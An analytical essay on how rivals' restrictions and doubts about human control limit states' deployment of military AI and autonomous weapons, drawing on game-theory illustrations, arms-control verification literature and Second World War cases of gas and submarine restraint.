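# How rivals' restrictions and unreliable human control limit a state's use of military AI

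## The two claimed limits on military AI

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces use, from software that suggests targets to weapons that attack by themselves. In May 2026 the South China Morning Post reported, in *Could military AI use be on agenda*, that militaries around the world were increasingly using it, including in the US-Israeli war on Iran. Rivals can hold back each other's use of military AI, although people usually cite rivalry between states to explain its spread and predict that more rivalry will spread it further and faster.

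On 20 November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that no major military operation should start without a person involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). One day earlier, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the United States began requiring a licence to sell advanced chips to data centres anywhere in the world that give Chinese companies large amounts of computing power.

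The understanding, if both sides keep to it, is a self-restriction, which is a limit that a state accepts on its own use of military AI, alone or by agreement. The chip rule is an imposed restriction, which is a limit that one state places on a rival's military AI by jamming, sabotage, threats or withholding supplies. The rule's text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), gives a military reason for it: the computing power it covers can train and run models that help to develop more effective weapons. People might call either measure a "rival's restriction", but a state under self-restriction chooses not to deploy military AI that it could deploy, while a state under imposed restriction may want to deploy it and be unable to, or decide that the consequences would be too severe.

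### From suggesting targets to attacking them

A decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends actions, such as targets, for a person to approve. The US military's Maven Smart System, for example, combines satellite images, drone video and other sensor data to mark objects that may be worth attacking, and officers decide what to do about them. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. Israel's Harpy, a small unmanned aircraft in use since the 1990s, circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar and then dives into it.

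The Harpy doesn't need advanced AI to count as an autonomous weapon. The US Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that the American definitions depend much more on the human operator's role in selecting and engaging targets than on how sophisticated the technology is. This is why they use the vocabulary of "loops", which describes that role.

With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. Remotely piloted drones are the familiar example. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) points out that they have little automation and that a person controls every use of their weapons. With a human on the loop, the machine attacks by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Many warships carry the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that in automatic mode finds, tracks and fires at incoming missiles unless the crew stops it. With a human out of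 the loop, nobody supervises the attack, as with the Harpy once it is in the air.

Even descriptions of the same US policy, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons, differ on whether the Phalanx counts as an autonomous weapon. The Congressional Research Service equates the directive's autonomous weapons with "human out of the loop" and contrasts them with weapons under human supervision. But DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes the directive's full definition, which includes weapons that an operator can override, as long as the weapons can select and engage targets without further input after activation. The wider definition is more useful here because a supervisor who could intervene may never do so in practice, and whether supervisors do intervene is one of the points in dispute.

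There is no internationally agreed definition of autonomous weapons, and Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, from July 2026, criticizes people for routinely conflating the categories. This ambiguity matters for any promise between rivals. Bessent's formula, a human being involved, would fit both an officer who approves each strike and a president who orders an operation to begin and leaves the rest to machines.

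The boundary is also getting harder to draw for software. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, argues that the definition of a weapon should cover the software that fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike, as well as the drone that delivers the explosive. If software picks the target and an officer taps "approve" a few seconds later, a human is formally in the loop, but the system may work much like an autonomous weapon. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, because the capabilities were changing so fast.

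### What human control consists of

Human control is people's ability to understand, approve, limit and stop what a system does. Terms such as "human in the loop" describe only whether a person can act around the moment of attack.

Horowitz and Scharre test the idea of "meaningful human control", a phrase that the campaign group Article 36 introduced in 2013, with the case of a fighter pilot who fires a missile at an aircraft too far away to see. The pilot may have seconds to decide, knows about the target only through sensors and processors, and relies on computers to steer the missile after launch. Horowitz and Scharre still count this as control. They say any weapon should meet three conditions: operators make informed, conscious decisions to use it; they know enough about the target, the weapon and the setting to judge whether the attack is lawful; and designers, testers and trainers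 have done the work that makes the weapon controllable. Without the training or the information, a pilot would still make the decision to fire but would have little control.

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint report of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI and the International Committee of the Red Cross, traces the core problem with autonomous weapons to how they start an attack. Something in the environment triggers them, so the user does not know or choose the specific target, or the time or place of the strike. Someone who launches a Harpy knows roughly where it will search and that it will hunt radars, but not which radar it will hit or when.

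Much of the control over such a weapon has to come before launch. Boulanin and colleagues would limit the types of target it can attack and the area and duration of its operation, and would require a way to switch it off. They would also restrict where it is used, for example to places without civilians, and let users supervise it and intervene when necessary. A ship's gun that fires only at fast objects closing on the ship is under fairly tight control by this standard, even when nobody approves each shot. A claim that a system is or isn't "under human control" is therefore more useful if it specifies which of these measures are in place.

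### Building a weapon and deploying it

Deployment means putting a system into service and using it, not researching or building it. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* lists design, development, acquisition, testing, fielding and employment separately, and only the last two are deployment in this sense.

A military can move quickly through one stage of developing a weapon and still be slow at another. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, gives the example of the F-35 fighter. It went into production before its first test flight, which a senior Pentagon official later called "acquisition malpractice", and it still took 25 years from conception to first operational deployment.

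The two measures of November 2026 apply at different stages. The Trump-Xi understanding, as Bessent described it, covers how forces fight and leaves both countries free to research, build and stockpile. The chip rule mostly restricts the computing power that companies need to train and run advanced models. It limits deployment only if the shortage eventually keeps a system out of service or makes it worse. A limit at one stage does not automatically apply at the other. A state can store a finished autonomous weapon for years and issue it in the first week of a war, and a state that falls behind in research can still field the weapons it has.

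So slow deployment also proves little by itself. Scharre notes that bureaucratic obstacles slow the US military's adoption of AI in many areas. Showing that something has capped deployment requires some reason to think that the state would otherwise have gone further.

### Two claims, and what their opponents expect

The first claim is that a rival's restrictions can limit a state's own deployment of military AI. Suppose a government is deciding whether to station drones along a disputed border and let them choose their own targets. If its neighbour visibly keeps similar drones out of service, the government loses its most urgent reason to deploy them. If the neighbour threatens to respond by deploying its own, or to strike the bases the drones fly from, deployment might make the government less safe. And if the neighbour's allies withhold the chips the drones need, or the neighbour's jammers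 bring the drones down, the government may have no drones worth deploying.

Each of these limits can also encourage a state to use military AI. A neighbour's restraint gives other states a chance to gain an advantage by moving first. Threats can persuade a government that it needs the weapon, a cut in supplies can push it to make its own chips, and jamming gives it a good reason to build drones that need no radio link to a human pilot.

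The competing expectation is that rivalry makes every state deploy military AI sooner, including states that would prefer that nobody deployed it. Scharre describes this as a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less secure. He does not think "arms race" is the right term, since military spending on AI was too small when he wrote. He sees two ways the dilemma could develop.

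Machines react faster than people, so a state that keeps people in its combat decisions may fear losing to one that doesn't. Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, asked in 2016 what the country should do if rivals' "Terminators are able to make decisions faster, even if they're bad". Machines with poor judgement would still justify this fear if they were quick enough to win.

A state that wants to field a system before its rivals may also skip tests it would otherwise run. Militaries do this even when they aren't racing a rival. Under schedule pressure, the US V-22 Osprey aircraft programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow effect, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline. Scharre worries that competition would add to the pressure to cut testing for AI, whose failures are harder to foresee.

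The second claim is that doubts about human command and supervision can also limit deployment. A commander who can't predict what a weapon will attack, or can't call it back, has a strong reason not to use it. That reason holds even without a treaty or concern for the enemy's welfare, because an army that loses control of its weapons may hit its own troops or start a fight its government did not want. Horowitz and Scharre write that militaries generally have no interest in developing weapons they cannot control.

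The opposing expectation is that human error is a reason to automate more. People are slow, get tired, and are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite other evidence that should raise doubt. If supervisors add delay and catch few mistakes, a military might well decide to remove the supervisors.

A state that distrusts the machine has reason to keep people closely involved or not to use it. If the state distrusts the people instead, it has reason to rely on them less, unless the machine is unsafe without them, in which case it has reason not to deploy the system at all. The same fault can contribute to both kinds of distrust. The Federation of American Scientists reported at the time that the 2012 version of the Pentagon's directive listed human error and failures of human-machine interaction among the causes of unintended attacks, along with malfunctions,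 coding errors and degraded communications.

The directive also shows how the US Department of Defense tried to answer such doubts in 2012. If an unmanned aircraft or vehicle with semi-autonomous weapons lost communications, it could not select and attack targets that an authorised person had not already selected. But the department let human-supervised weapons select and engage targets themselves when an attack was too fast or too large for people to decide on each shot. This exception covered only the defence of bases and crewed vehicles, and the weapons could not select humans as targets.

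The two claimed limits may be linked, because rivals may affect how much human control a military requires. Horowitz and Scharre expect tolerance for risk to vary with military culture and strategic position, and they warn that a force may accept less control if it thinks it must keep pace with others. If they are right, a general's doubts could hold back an autonomous weapon when tensions are low but matter much less in a crisis.

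The evidence on these limits is uneven. Formal models can show when a state would do better to hold back, but not whether the real world meets their assumptions. The history of earlier weapons provides real outcomes, but the cases are few and the technology was different. In surveys and war games, people say or act out how they would respond to a rival without bearing the consequences. Laboratory experiments measure how often people catch a machine's mistakes, usually in calmer conditions than combat. Accidents show how control broke down in real systems, but not how often it held. The most direct evidence is how states behave, including what they promise and what they withhold from each other, but secrecy hides much of it, and a state may keep a weapon out of service only because it doesn't work yet.

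## Models of when a rival's conduct holds deployment down

Suppose two hostile states have each built an autonomous weapon and must decide whether to deploy it. The model below uses made-up numbers to illustrate how a rival's conduct and unreliable control together affect that decision.

If both states hold back, each gets 0. If one deploys alone, it gains a military advantage worth g = 4 and the other loses l = 10, assuming that falling behind hurts a state more than getting ahead helps it. If both deploy, the advantages cancel out. A state that deploys also has a probability p of losing control of its own weapon, in which case it loses K = 60. This loss might be dead soldiers or a war its government did not want. The expected loss from accidents is p × K for a state that deploys, whatever its rival does.

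A lone deployer therefore gets g − pK, the state it leaves behind gets −l, and two deployers get −pK each.

| Chance that control fails (p) | Expected accident cost (pK) | If the rival holds back | If the rival deploys | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | Deploy: 1; hold back: 0 | Deploy: −3; hold back: −10 | Deploy either way |
| 0.10 | 6 | Deploy: −2; hold back: 0 | Deploy: −6; hold back: −10 | Do what the rival does |
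| 0.20 | 12 | Deploy: −8; hold back: 0 | Deploy: −12; hold back: −10 | Hold back either way |

When control fails one time in twenty, accidents lower the payoff from deploying by only 3. If its rival holds back, a state gets 4 − 3 = 1 by deploying and 0 by holding back. If its rival deploys, it gets −3 by deploying and −10 by holding back. The rival faces the same choice, so each does better by deploying whatever the other does. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, because both states deploy and get −3, although each would get 0 if neither did.

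At one failure in ten, a state that deploys alone gets 4 − 6 = −2, so it has no reason to deploy if its rival holds back. If the rival deploys, deploying gets −6, which is still better than the −10 from holding back. This is an assurance game, in which each side prefers to hold back if, and only if, it expects the other to hold back. Mutual restraint and mutual deployment are both stable, and which one occurs depends on what each side expects the other to do.

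At a failure rate of one in five, the state holds back whatever the rival does, because the accident cost of 12 exceeds both the gain from deploying alone and the loss from falling behind. If the rival holds back, the state gets −8 by deploying and 0 by holding back. If the rival deploys, it gets −12 by deploying and −10 by holding back.

If p is below about 0.067, the accident cost is smaller than the gain, and a rival's restraint can't hold a state back in a single round. If p is above about 0.167, the accident cost is larger than the loss, and the state holds back whether or not its rival does. Between these values, the state needs some trust in its rival, but less when the weapon is less reliable. At p = 0.07, it should hold back only if it thinks the rival is at least 97 per cent likely to do the same, compared with 67 per cent at p = 0.10 and 17 per cent at p = 0.15.

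Governments act on their own estimates of p, which may be wrong. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, expects errors in both directions. Early in a technology's life, hype leads people to trust it more than it deserves. Later, the technology may improve faster than its reputation, leaving a "trust gap". One overconfident state is enough to undo restraint on both sides. If one government puts p at 0.05 and its rival puts it at 0.10, the confident government deploys regardless, and the doubtful one is then better off deploying too.

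The cost K also depends partly on attitude. Scharre reports in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* that more than 5,000 American service members died in accidents unrelated to war between 2006 and 2020, and he calls such rates business as usual. A military used to such losses may assign a lower cost to a weapon's malfunction than the state's foreign ministry would.

### The security dilemma without an arms race

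The political scientist Robert Jervis used both games in his 1978 article *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. He reasoned that rivals cooperate more readily when exploitation harms the victim less, when it benefits the exploiter less, and when mutual competition harms both sides more. In the illustration, these conditions correspond to a smaller l, a smaller g and a larger pK. He added that the dilemma eases when defence is stronger than attack and when each side can tell the other's defensive weapons from its offensive ones.

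Autonomous weapons do badly on that last condition. A ship's gun that shoots only at incoming missiles doesn't threaten anyone who isn't attacking the ship. But Altmann and Sauer (2017) point out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* that some defensive systems already aim automatically at the source of incoming fire, which blurs the distinction between defence and attack. A neighbour who sees a swarm of small drones near the border has even less evidence of which one it is meant for.

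None of this requires an arms race in the usual sense. Scharre objects to the phrase on the basis of Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, which requires two states' military budgets to grow abnormally fast because of their rivalry, at more than 10 per cent a year compared with a historical average of 4 to 5 per cent. He cites an estimate that the US Department of Defense spent about $5 billion on AI research and development in the 2020 fiscal year, roughly 0.7 per cent of its budget. He also compares AI to electricity, which has so many uses that counting it like missiles makes little sense.

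Scharre is right about the spending he measured, but two states can be caught in a prisoner's dilemma over a weapon that costs very little. The phrase "arms race" still matters because a government that hears it constantly will expect its rival to deploy, and in an assurance game that expectation is reason enough to deploy first. Scharre advises governments to avoid the phrase because it may encourage others to take shortcuts on testing.

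### Repeated choices and tacit bargaining

States that remain rivals for decades face the same choice many times, which can sustain restraint even in the prisoner's dilemma. Each state might hold back until the other deploys, then deploy permanently in retaliation. If p is again 0.05, a state that deploys first gains 1 in that period and loses 3 in every later one.

Whether this deters the government depends on how much it cares about the future. Let d be the value it puts on a payoff in the next period, as a fraction of the same payoff now. The government gains from breaking the pattern only if the immediate gain of 1 is greater than 3d/(1 − d), the value today of losing 3 in every later period. Restraint therefore holds if d is at least 0.25. Most governments should meet that threshold unless they expect a war or a coup very soon.

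Secrecy makes the standard much harder to meet. If cheating stays hidden for five periods, the cheating state gains 1 in each period before retaliation begins, and restraint holds only if d⁵ is at least 0.25, which requires a weight of at least about 0.76. For ten periods, the weight must be at least about 0.87. The calculation assumes that the other state doesn't notice its loss at the time, which is plausible if the loss is a weaker position in a war that hasn't started.

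Permanent retaliation also has a serious weakness, since a single false report of cheating would end restraint for good. A state could instead retaliate for one period and then hold back again. When cheating is visible at once, this milder threat works with a weight of one third, which is not much more than permanent retaliation requires.

The economist Thomas Schelling called what such rivals do "tacit bargaining". In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he argued that enemies who cannot or will not negotiate can still arrive at limits by watching each other's conduct. Both sides must recognise these limits without discussion, so "none" works better than "a moderate amount". A rule that no armed drone crosses a certain river would qualify. A rule that an officer must approve every strike is just as simple to state, but the other side can't see whether anyone is following it.

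### Checking limits on software

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) shows that fear of cheating does not fully explain why states so seldom agree to limit arms. A state could always open its bases to verification, in which inspectors check that it keeps to a limit it has accepted. If inspectors could go anywhere without notice, they would catch any cheating, and an agreement would save both sides money however much they distrusted each other.

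Coe and Vaynman's own explanation is that inspectors who check a base for forbidden weapons also learn how to attack it. An agreement has to reveal enough to expose cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit what it has learned. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both requirements. The two find this trade-off in arms races that account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries.

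They also work out when an agreement can survive without inspectors, on intelligence alone. In their model one state might arm in secret and the other watches for it. The agreement holds if

d[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ dλ(W − V) − k

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. In each period a secret effort costs k and succeeds with probability λ. Success gives the cheater a position worth W, compared with V if the agreement collapsed. The left-hand side is what the cheater stands to lose. S is the most the other party can offer as a reward for compliance. The cheater forfeits S if the effort succeeds, because success reveals the effort, or if the effort fails and the other party still detects it, with probability τ. As before, d is the weight on the next period.

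This formula fits autonomy set by software badly. A state that already owns remotely controlled drones can make them autonomous quickly and cheaply, so λ is high and k is low, which both increase the temptation. Coe and Vaynman also assume that a successful effort becomes known at once. That is reasonable for a nuclear test, but a change in a drone's software might stay secret until the drone attacks something, so the formula is too optimistic for this case.

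In practice, according to Altmann and Sauer, autonomy might be "little more than a checkbox" on a screen. A remotely controlled drone and an autonomous one can look the same from outside, so an inspector couldn't tell them apart by counting or measuring them. They think no state would let foreigners inspect the software that runs its weapons. Even if one did, it could change the software back within minutes of the inspectors leaving.

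Military AI is an unusually difficult case even by the standards of arms control. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, compared 24 military technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses and how widely armed forces and the economy use them. They found almost no agreements on widely used technologies whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. They call this combination the "dead zone" and expect AI to belong there. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, contrast AI with two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside but that inspectors could tell apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. AI gives off nothing comparable, and experts do not yet agree on how to infer a neural network's behaviour from its internal workings.

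To get around the problem, Altmann and Sauer suggest "glass boxes", tamper-resistant recorders that store the data passing between a weapon and its operator. Other states could demand the records after a suspicious attack. Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting what states do with AI instead of what they possess, though they concede that other states would then discover a violation only after the damage was done. Both proposals would expose cheating sooner once fighting has begun, but a state could still prepare in secret for years during peacetime.

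Vaynman and Volpe propose another approach in an essay for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the RAND Corporation and the University of Pennsylvania. A "cartel" of leading states and companies would give military AI distinct hardware or verifiable watermarks. This would help an observer distinguish a military drone from a delivery drone. It would be less useful for verifying a limit on autonomy, because autonomous and remotely controlled military drones would both be marked as military.

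### Speed and the pull towards delegation

Speed is the main reason to expect restraint to fail. A remotely controlled aircraft has to wait for a signal to reach its operator and for the operator to decide. Altmann and Sauer argue that an aircraft without this delay would have a clear tactical advantage, so the first major power to deploy such weapons would push others to follow. The weapons would also be fairly easy to copy, since their decisive component is software, which rivals can steal.

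In the illustration, speed raises l, the loss that a slower state suffers. If l doubles to 20, deploying against an armed rival at p = 0.20 still brings −12, but holding back now brings −20. A state that would have held back whatever its rival did now holds back only if its rival does.

Speed also makes accidents more dangerous. Altmann and Sauer imagine two swarms facing each other in a crisis, each controlled by software that must react within a fraction of a second. A glint of sunlight mistaken for a rocket flame could set off an exchange of fire before anybody understood what was happening. They worry about escalation, in which a dispute or conflict becomes more violent or spreads, whether or not anyone intends it. As evidence that interacting algorithms can spiral out of control, they cite two booksellers' pricing programs that in 2011 drove the price of an out-of-print biology textbook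 to $23.7 million. Authorities at stock exchanges can halt trading when something similar happens, but no authority could halt a battle between two states.

If they are right, control fails more often when both sides deploy, and this changes the game again. Suppose p is 0.05 for a lone deployer but 0.20 when two autonomous forces meet. Deploying alone still brings 1, but deploying after the rival has done so brings −12, compared with −10 for staying out. This is a game of chicken, in which the rival's deployment holds the other state back and its restraint would encourage the other to deploy. Each side would want to move first and to appear unable to turn back, so the result would hardly be stable.

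Horowitz's work on autonomous weapons, described in GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, starts from the same two features, greater speed and less human control, but he is less sure where they lead. NTI's *Risky Business* reports his remark that fighting at machine speed can bring a quicker victory but also a quicker defeat. In his 2026 article, he argues that militaries "want their systems to work" and that leaders dislike limiting their own options over escalation. He also describes the difficulty of validating AI in critical systems as a key obstacle to its adoption by the American military. Faster computers might even slow a crisis down, because earlier warning of a missile launch would give leaders more time to think.

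Horowitz expects a nuclear-armed state's use of AI to depend heavily on its second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. A government confident of this ability has little need to take risks with AI, while one that fears losing it may hand more decisions to machines. In the illustration, a secure arsenal makes l small. The US Air Force planned a crew for its B-21 bomber, and the general in charge of its bombers said in 2016 that he liked having a man in the loop, particularly for nuclear missions. Russia, by contrast, has announced a nuclear-armed underwater drone, which Horowitz treats as a large exception to his argument.

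Horowitz's reasoning is most persuasive for nuclear weapons, where K is very large. The case for speed is much stronger for a small drone over a trench, because a malfunction would do its owner little harm. He also says there isn't yet enough evidence to settle the question for nuclear forces.

### Promises that a rival can believe

In an assurance game, two governments could escape mutual deployment if each convinced the other that it would hold back. Promises alone achieve little, because a government that planned to deploy would make the same promises. International relations scholars therefore look for costly signals, which are actions whose costs convey information about a state's intentions or change its incentives.

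In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) apply this idea to an extreme case, asking how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. One method is "tying hands", which means creating a penalty for breaking one's own promise, for example by making the promise in public so that voters and allies would punish a breach. In the illustration, lone deployment brings a net gain of 1 at p = 0.05. If breaking a public promise lowered a government's payoff by 2, that gain would disappear and the prisoner's dilemma would become an assurance game.

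Patell and Guest identify two reasons why such a promise may fail. The "power shift problem" is that AI could later make breaking the promise far more rewarding than it is today. If g rose from 4 to 50, the gain from lone deployment would be 47, and a penalty of 2 would not deter it. The "type shift problem" is that governments change. A rival may believe today's president and still worry about the next one, or about how gaining great power would change the current one. Patell and Guest also doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country benefited.

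Ordinary autonomous weapons offer smaller gains than the decisive advantage Patell and Guest consider, so the loss of reputation should matter more. Leadership turnover affects every kind of promise, but it may help as well as hurt. According to a summary on the New Books Network, Jane Vaynman argues in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) that uncertainty from leadership changes or social unrest can make arms control possible.

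A state could go further and remove its own option to deploy, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. A drone whose firing circuit physically required a signal from an operator would come close to this. But the rival would have to inspect the circuit, and the drone would be useless wherever the rival jammed the signal.

Autonomy can also weaken a state's ability to give assurances. Leys (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, draws on Schelling's point that a threat works only if the other side believes that complying will keep it safe. In one of his scenarios, the United States sends autonomous submersibles to sink Chinese warships, and the fighting destroys the satellites that carry orders to them. Two weeks later the two countries agree to a ceasefire. A submersible that never received the news sinks a cruiser, and China walks out of the talks. A government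 that foresaw this would have a reason not to deploy weapons it couldn't recall, even if it were certain they would hit the right targets.

### Threats of sabotage

A rival can also hold a state back by threatening to sabotage what it builds. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) predict this for the most advanced AI. They reason that a state would be in danger whether its rival kept or lost control of a vastly more powerful AI, so the state would disable the rival's project before it was finished. Since each side can foresee this, they expect neither to make an open bid for dominance. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy.

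*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes sabotage measures that escalate from cyberattacks and the corruption of models to the destruction of data centres or chip supplies. It says the arrangement is stable only if each side can see and sabotage the other's work. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that under MAIM a state's effort to slow its rival also slows its own development, the reverse of what people expect from a race.

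In the illustration, with p = 0.05, such a threat removes the attraction of deploying alone if it carries an expected loss of more than 1. To hold back a state whose rival has already deployed, the expected loss must exceed 7, the difference between −3 and −10. A modest threat can therefore preserve mutual restraint, but a much larger one is needed to restore it after a state has deployed.

It is doubtful that states could make threats of the right size. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, observes that a state may expect to get away with sabotage if nobody can prove who did it. But attacks small enough to conceal may do too little damage, while an attack large enough to stop a major programme would be easier to trace and could start a war. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if companies protect their projects well against hackers and saboteurs, missiles may be the only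 threat left, and the situation becomes very unstable.

In an essay in the same collection, James Fearon questions the motive for sabotage. He argues that even very advanced AI would not let a state destroy a well-prepared nuclear rival's arsenal in one strike, or block its retaliation completely. If so, falling behind in AI would not threaten a nuclear power's survival, and a nuclear power would have less reason to risk war by sabotaging a rival's data centre. Mueller answers that leaders act on what they believe, so a government that wrongly feared a disarming strike might still attack first.

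MAIM limits the development of exceptionally powerful AI systems, not the deployment of ordinary military AI. Developing such systems requires large, visible data centres. A state could comply fully with this limit and still send autonomous drones to the front.

### Races that lower safety

So far, p has been a property of the weapon, but in practice it also depends on how much testing a state chooses to do. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model this choice in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each decides how much care to take. More care slows progress but lowers the chance that the winner's AI causes a disaster for everyone.

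The teams end up taking less care than would be best for them together. More teams or greater enmity between them can make the danger worse. If two teams know each other's abilities and each considers the other's victory as bad as a disaster, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows, and neither takes any when they are level. A high risk of accidents discourages deployment in the two-state illustration but not in the race model, where the winner takes everything and a cautious loser gets nothing. The race model therefore suits a technology that would decide a conflict outright better than it suits another type of drone.

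Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also find that information can increase the danger, because teams that know they are close cut more corners. Learning that a rival is nearly as capable encourages haste if no limit exists. Verification can still support restraint in a repeated game, because it shows whether a rival is keeping to a limit. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that uncertainty about rivals' progress is the greater danger and that a faster, more open race could be safer. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that competition is already making companies careless.

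A race can also weaken safety rules. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, describes a "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win at AI. Officials and companies cite the rival's progress to justify dropping their own rules, and each country's decision gives the other a new argument for doing the same. Abiri thinks this is a bad bargain because leads don't last. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months.

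In the illustration, a short-lived lead means a small g, which favours restraint. But Abiri's evidence comes mostly from commercial AI and civilian regulation. An army that expects a war next month may value even a brief advantage, and militaries have reasons to test their weapons whether or not regulators require it.

Better testing can undermine restraint. Suppose engineers cut the chance of failure from 0.10 to 0.05, and two states that had been holding back, with a payoff of 0 each, would now gain by deploying alone. Both would deploy, and each would end up with −3. To benefit from the improvement, they would need some way to keep each other from deploying, such as the threat of retaliation in later rounds.

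## Earlier weapons that rivals did or did not limit

The threat of retaliation that sustains restraint in the models has a long history in practice. States have tried to limit weapons since antiquity, and some kept to the limits even while fighting each other. Megan Lamberth and Paul Scharre looked for the reasons in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They collected successful and failed attempts at control, from ancient bans on poison to recent treaties.

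Lamberth and Scharre counted an attempt to limit a weapon as a success if states held back in developing, building, deploying or using it. A treaty that everyone broke was therefore a failure, and an unwritten understanding could be a success. Their 2023 update of the argument, *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of neutron bombs, which the United States and the Soviet Union refrained from deploying even though they had no formal agreement.

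A government first has to want to limit a weapon. It weighs the weapon's value to its own forces against the harm the weapon would do in enemy hands, and usually gives more weight to the military value. Nuclear weapons do far more harm than chemical weapons, yet most states have given up chemical weapons, while the nuclear powers have kept their nuclear arsenals.

The limit also has to be workable, which is easier if it is clear, if forces can obey it in combat, if each side can see whether the other is obeying, and if only a few states need to agree. In war, complete bans such as "no gas" lasted better than rules that allowed a weapon against some targets and not others. The American and Soviet missile treaties worked for years despite very complicated rules, but they needed only two parties and governed what those parties built in peacetime. Whether an agreement was legally binding made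 little difference. Lamberth and Scharre conclude that in wartime states mostly kept to limits because they feared the enemy would retaliate in kind.

The political scientist Jeffrey Legro offers a different explanation in *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* (1994). He compares how Britain and Germany treated three kinds of warfare that both had wanted to restrict. He argues that the culture of each armed service, meaning its beliefs about the best way to fight, strongly influenced which restrictions survived.

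### Poison gas

The first ban on gas, agreed in 1899, covered only projectiles, so Germany technically complied when it released chlorine from canisters at Ypres in 1915. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned all use of gas in war, but Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared that it would stop binding them if an enemy broke it. This in effect reduced it to a promise not to use gas first. Britain and Germany repeated that promise to each other when war began in 1939, and neither used gas against the other's forces.

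Gas had some military value. It forces enemy soldiers to fight in masks, which slow them down and spoil their aim. The general in charge of German chemical warfare thought an attacker who achieved surprise would have the advantage. British officers who tested gas spray in December 1939 called it "a potential weapon of great value".

Gas suited neither Britain's nor Germany's way of fighting. According to Legro, British army officers remembered how gas had brought civilian chemists into their affairs in the First World War, and the Royal Air Force did not want it to replace explosives in its bombers. German generals planned fast breakthroughs by tanks and motorised troops, and gas would have clogged their supply lines.

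Several incidents could have led to a gas war, but neither side used them to start one. Polish troops used mustard gas while defending a bridge at Jasło in 1939 and killed German soldiers. The German army assumed the Polish high command hadn't ordered it, and General Halder stopped the foreign ministry from using the incident as propaganda. In December 1943, in the Italian port of Bari, German bombs hit an American supply ship carrying 2,000 mustard gas bombs. About 1,000 civilians died, as well as soldiers, and the Allies tried to conceal what had happened. At Anzio, a German shell released gas from an Allied depot, and the cloud drifted towards the German lines. The Allied commander told his German counterpart, who believed him, that it was an accident.

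Legro attributes this forbearance to military culture, but a government that fears a gas war also has good reason to overlook an accident. One of his cases partly separates the two explanations. In 1942 the British army wanted to ignore evidence that Japan was using gas in China, because Japan might have used it next against India. By 1944 India was no longer at risk, but the British chiefs of staff still refused to accept the evidence. They still had to consider that Germany might use gas, so fear could also explain their refusal. Most likely, neither army wanted to use gas enough to risk a gas attack in return.

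### Submarines against merchant ships

Naval powers agreed in 1930, and again in 1936, that a submarine could not sink a merchant or passenger ship without first providing for the safety of the people on board. Lamberth and Scharre think the rule failed because a submarine that surfaces to give a warning loses its concealment, which is its main protection. Germany had tried to comply with similar rules early in the First World War and found that even a lightly armed merchant ship could threaten a surfaced submarine.

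Hitler nevertheless ordered his navy to obey the restrictions on submarine attacks in 1939. Unrestricted attacks had helped to bring the United States into the First World War, and he hoped to avoid fighting either Britain or America. On 3 September, the day Britain declared war, the German submarine U-30 torpedoed the British liner *Athenia* and killed 112 people. Its captain said he had mistaken the ship for an armed cruiser because it was zigzagging without lights. Legro finds that the liner had its lights on and was not zigzagging, that the evening was clear, and that the submarine came close enough to see that the liner had no guns. Legro blames the captain's training. Karl Dönitz, who commanded the submarine force, had taught his crews to be aggressive and never miss an opportunity, and they received instructions on the restrictions only on the eve of war.

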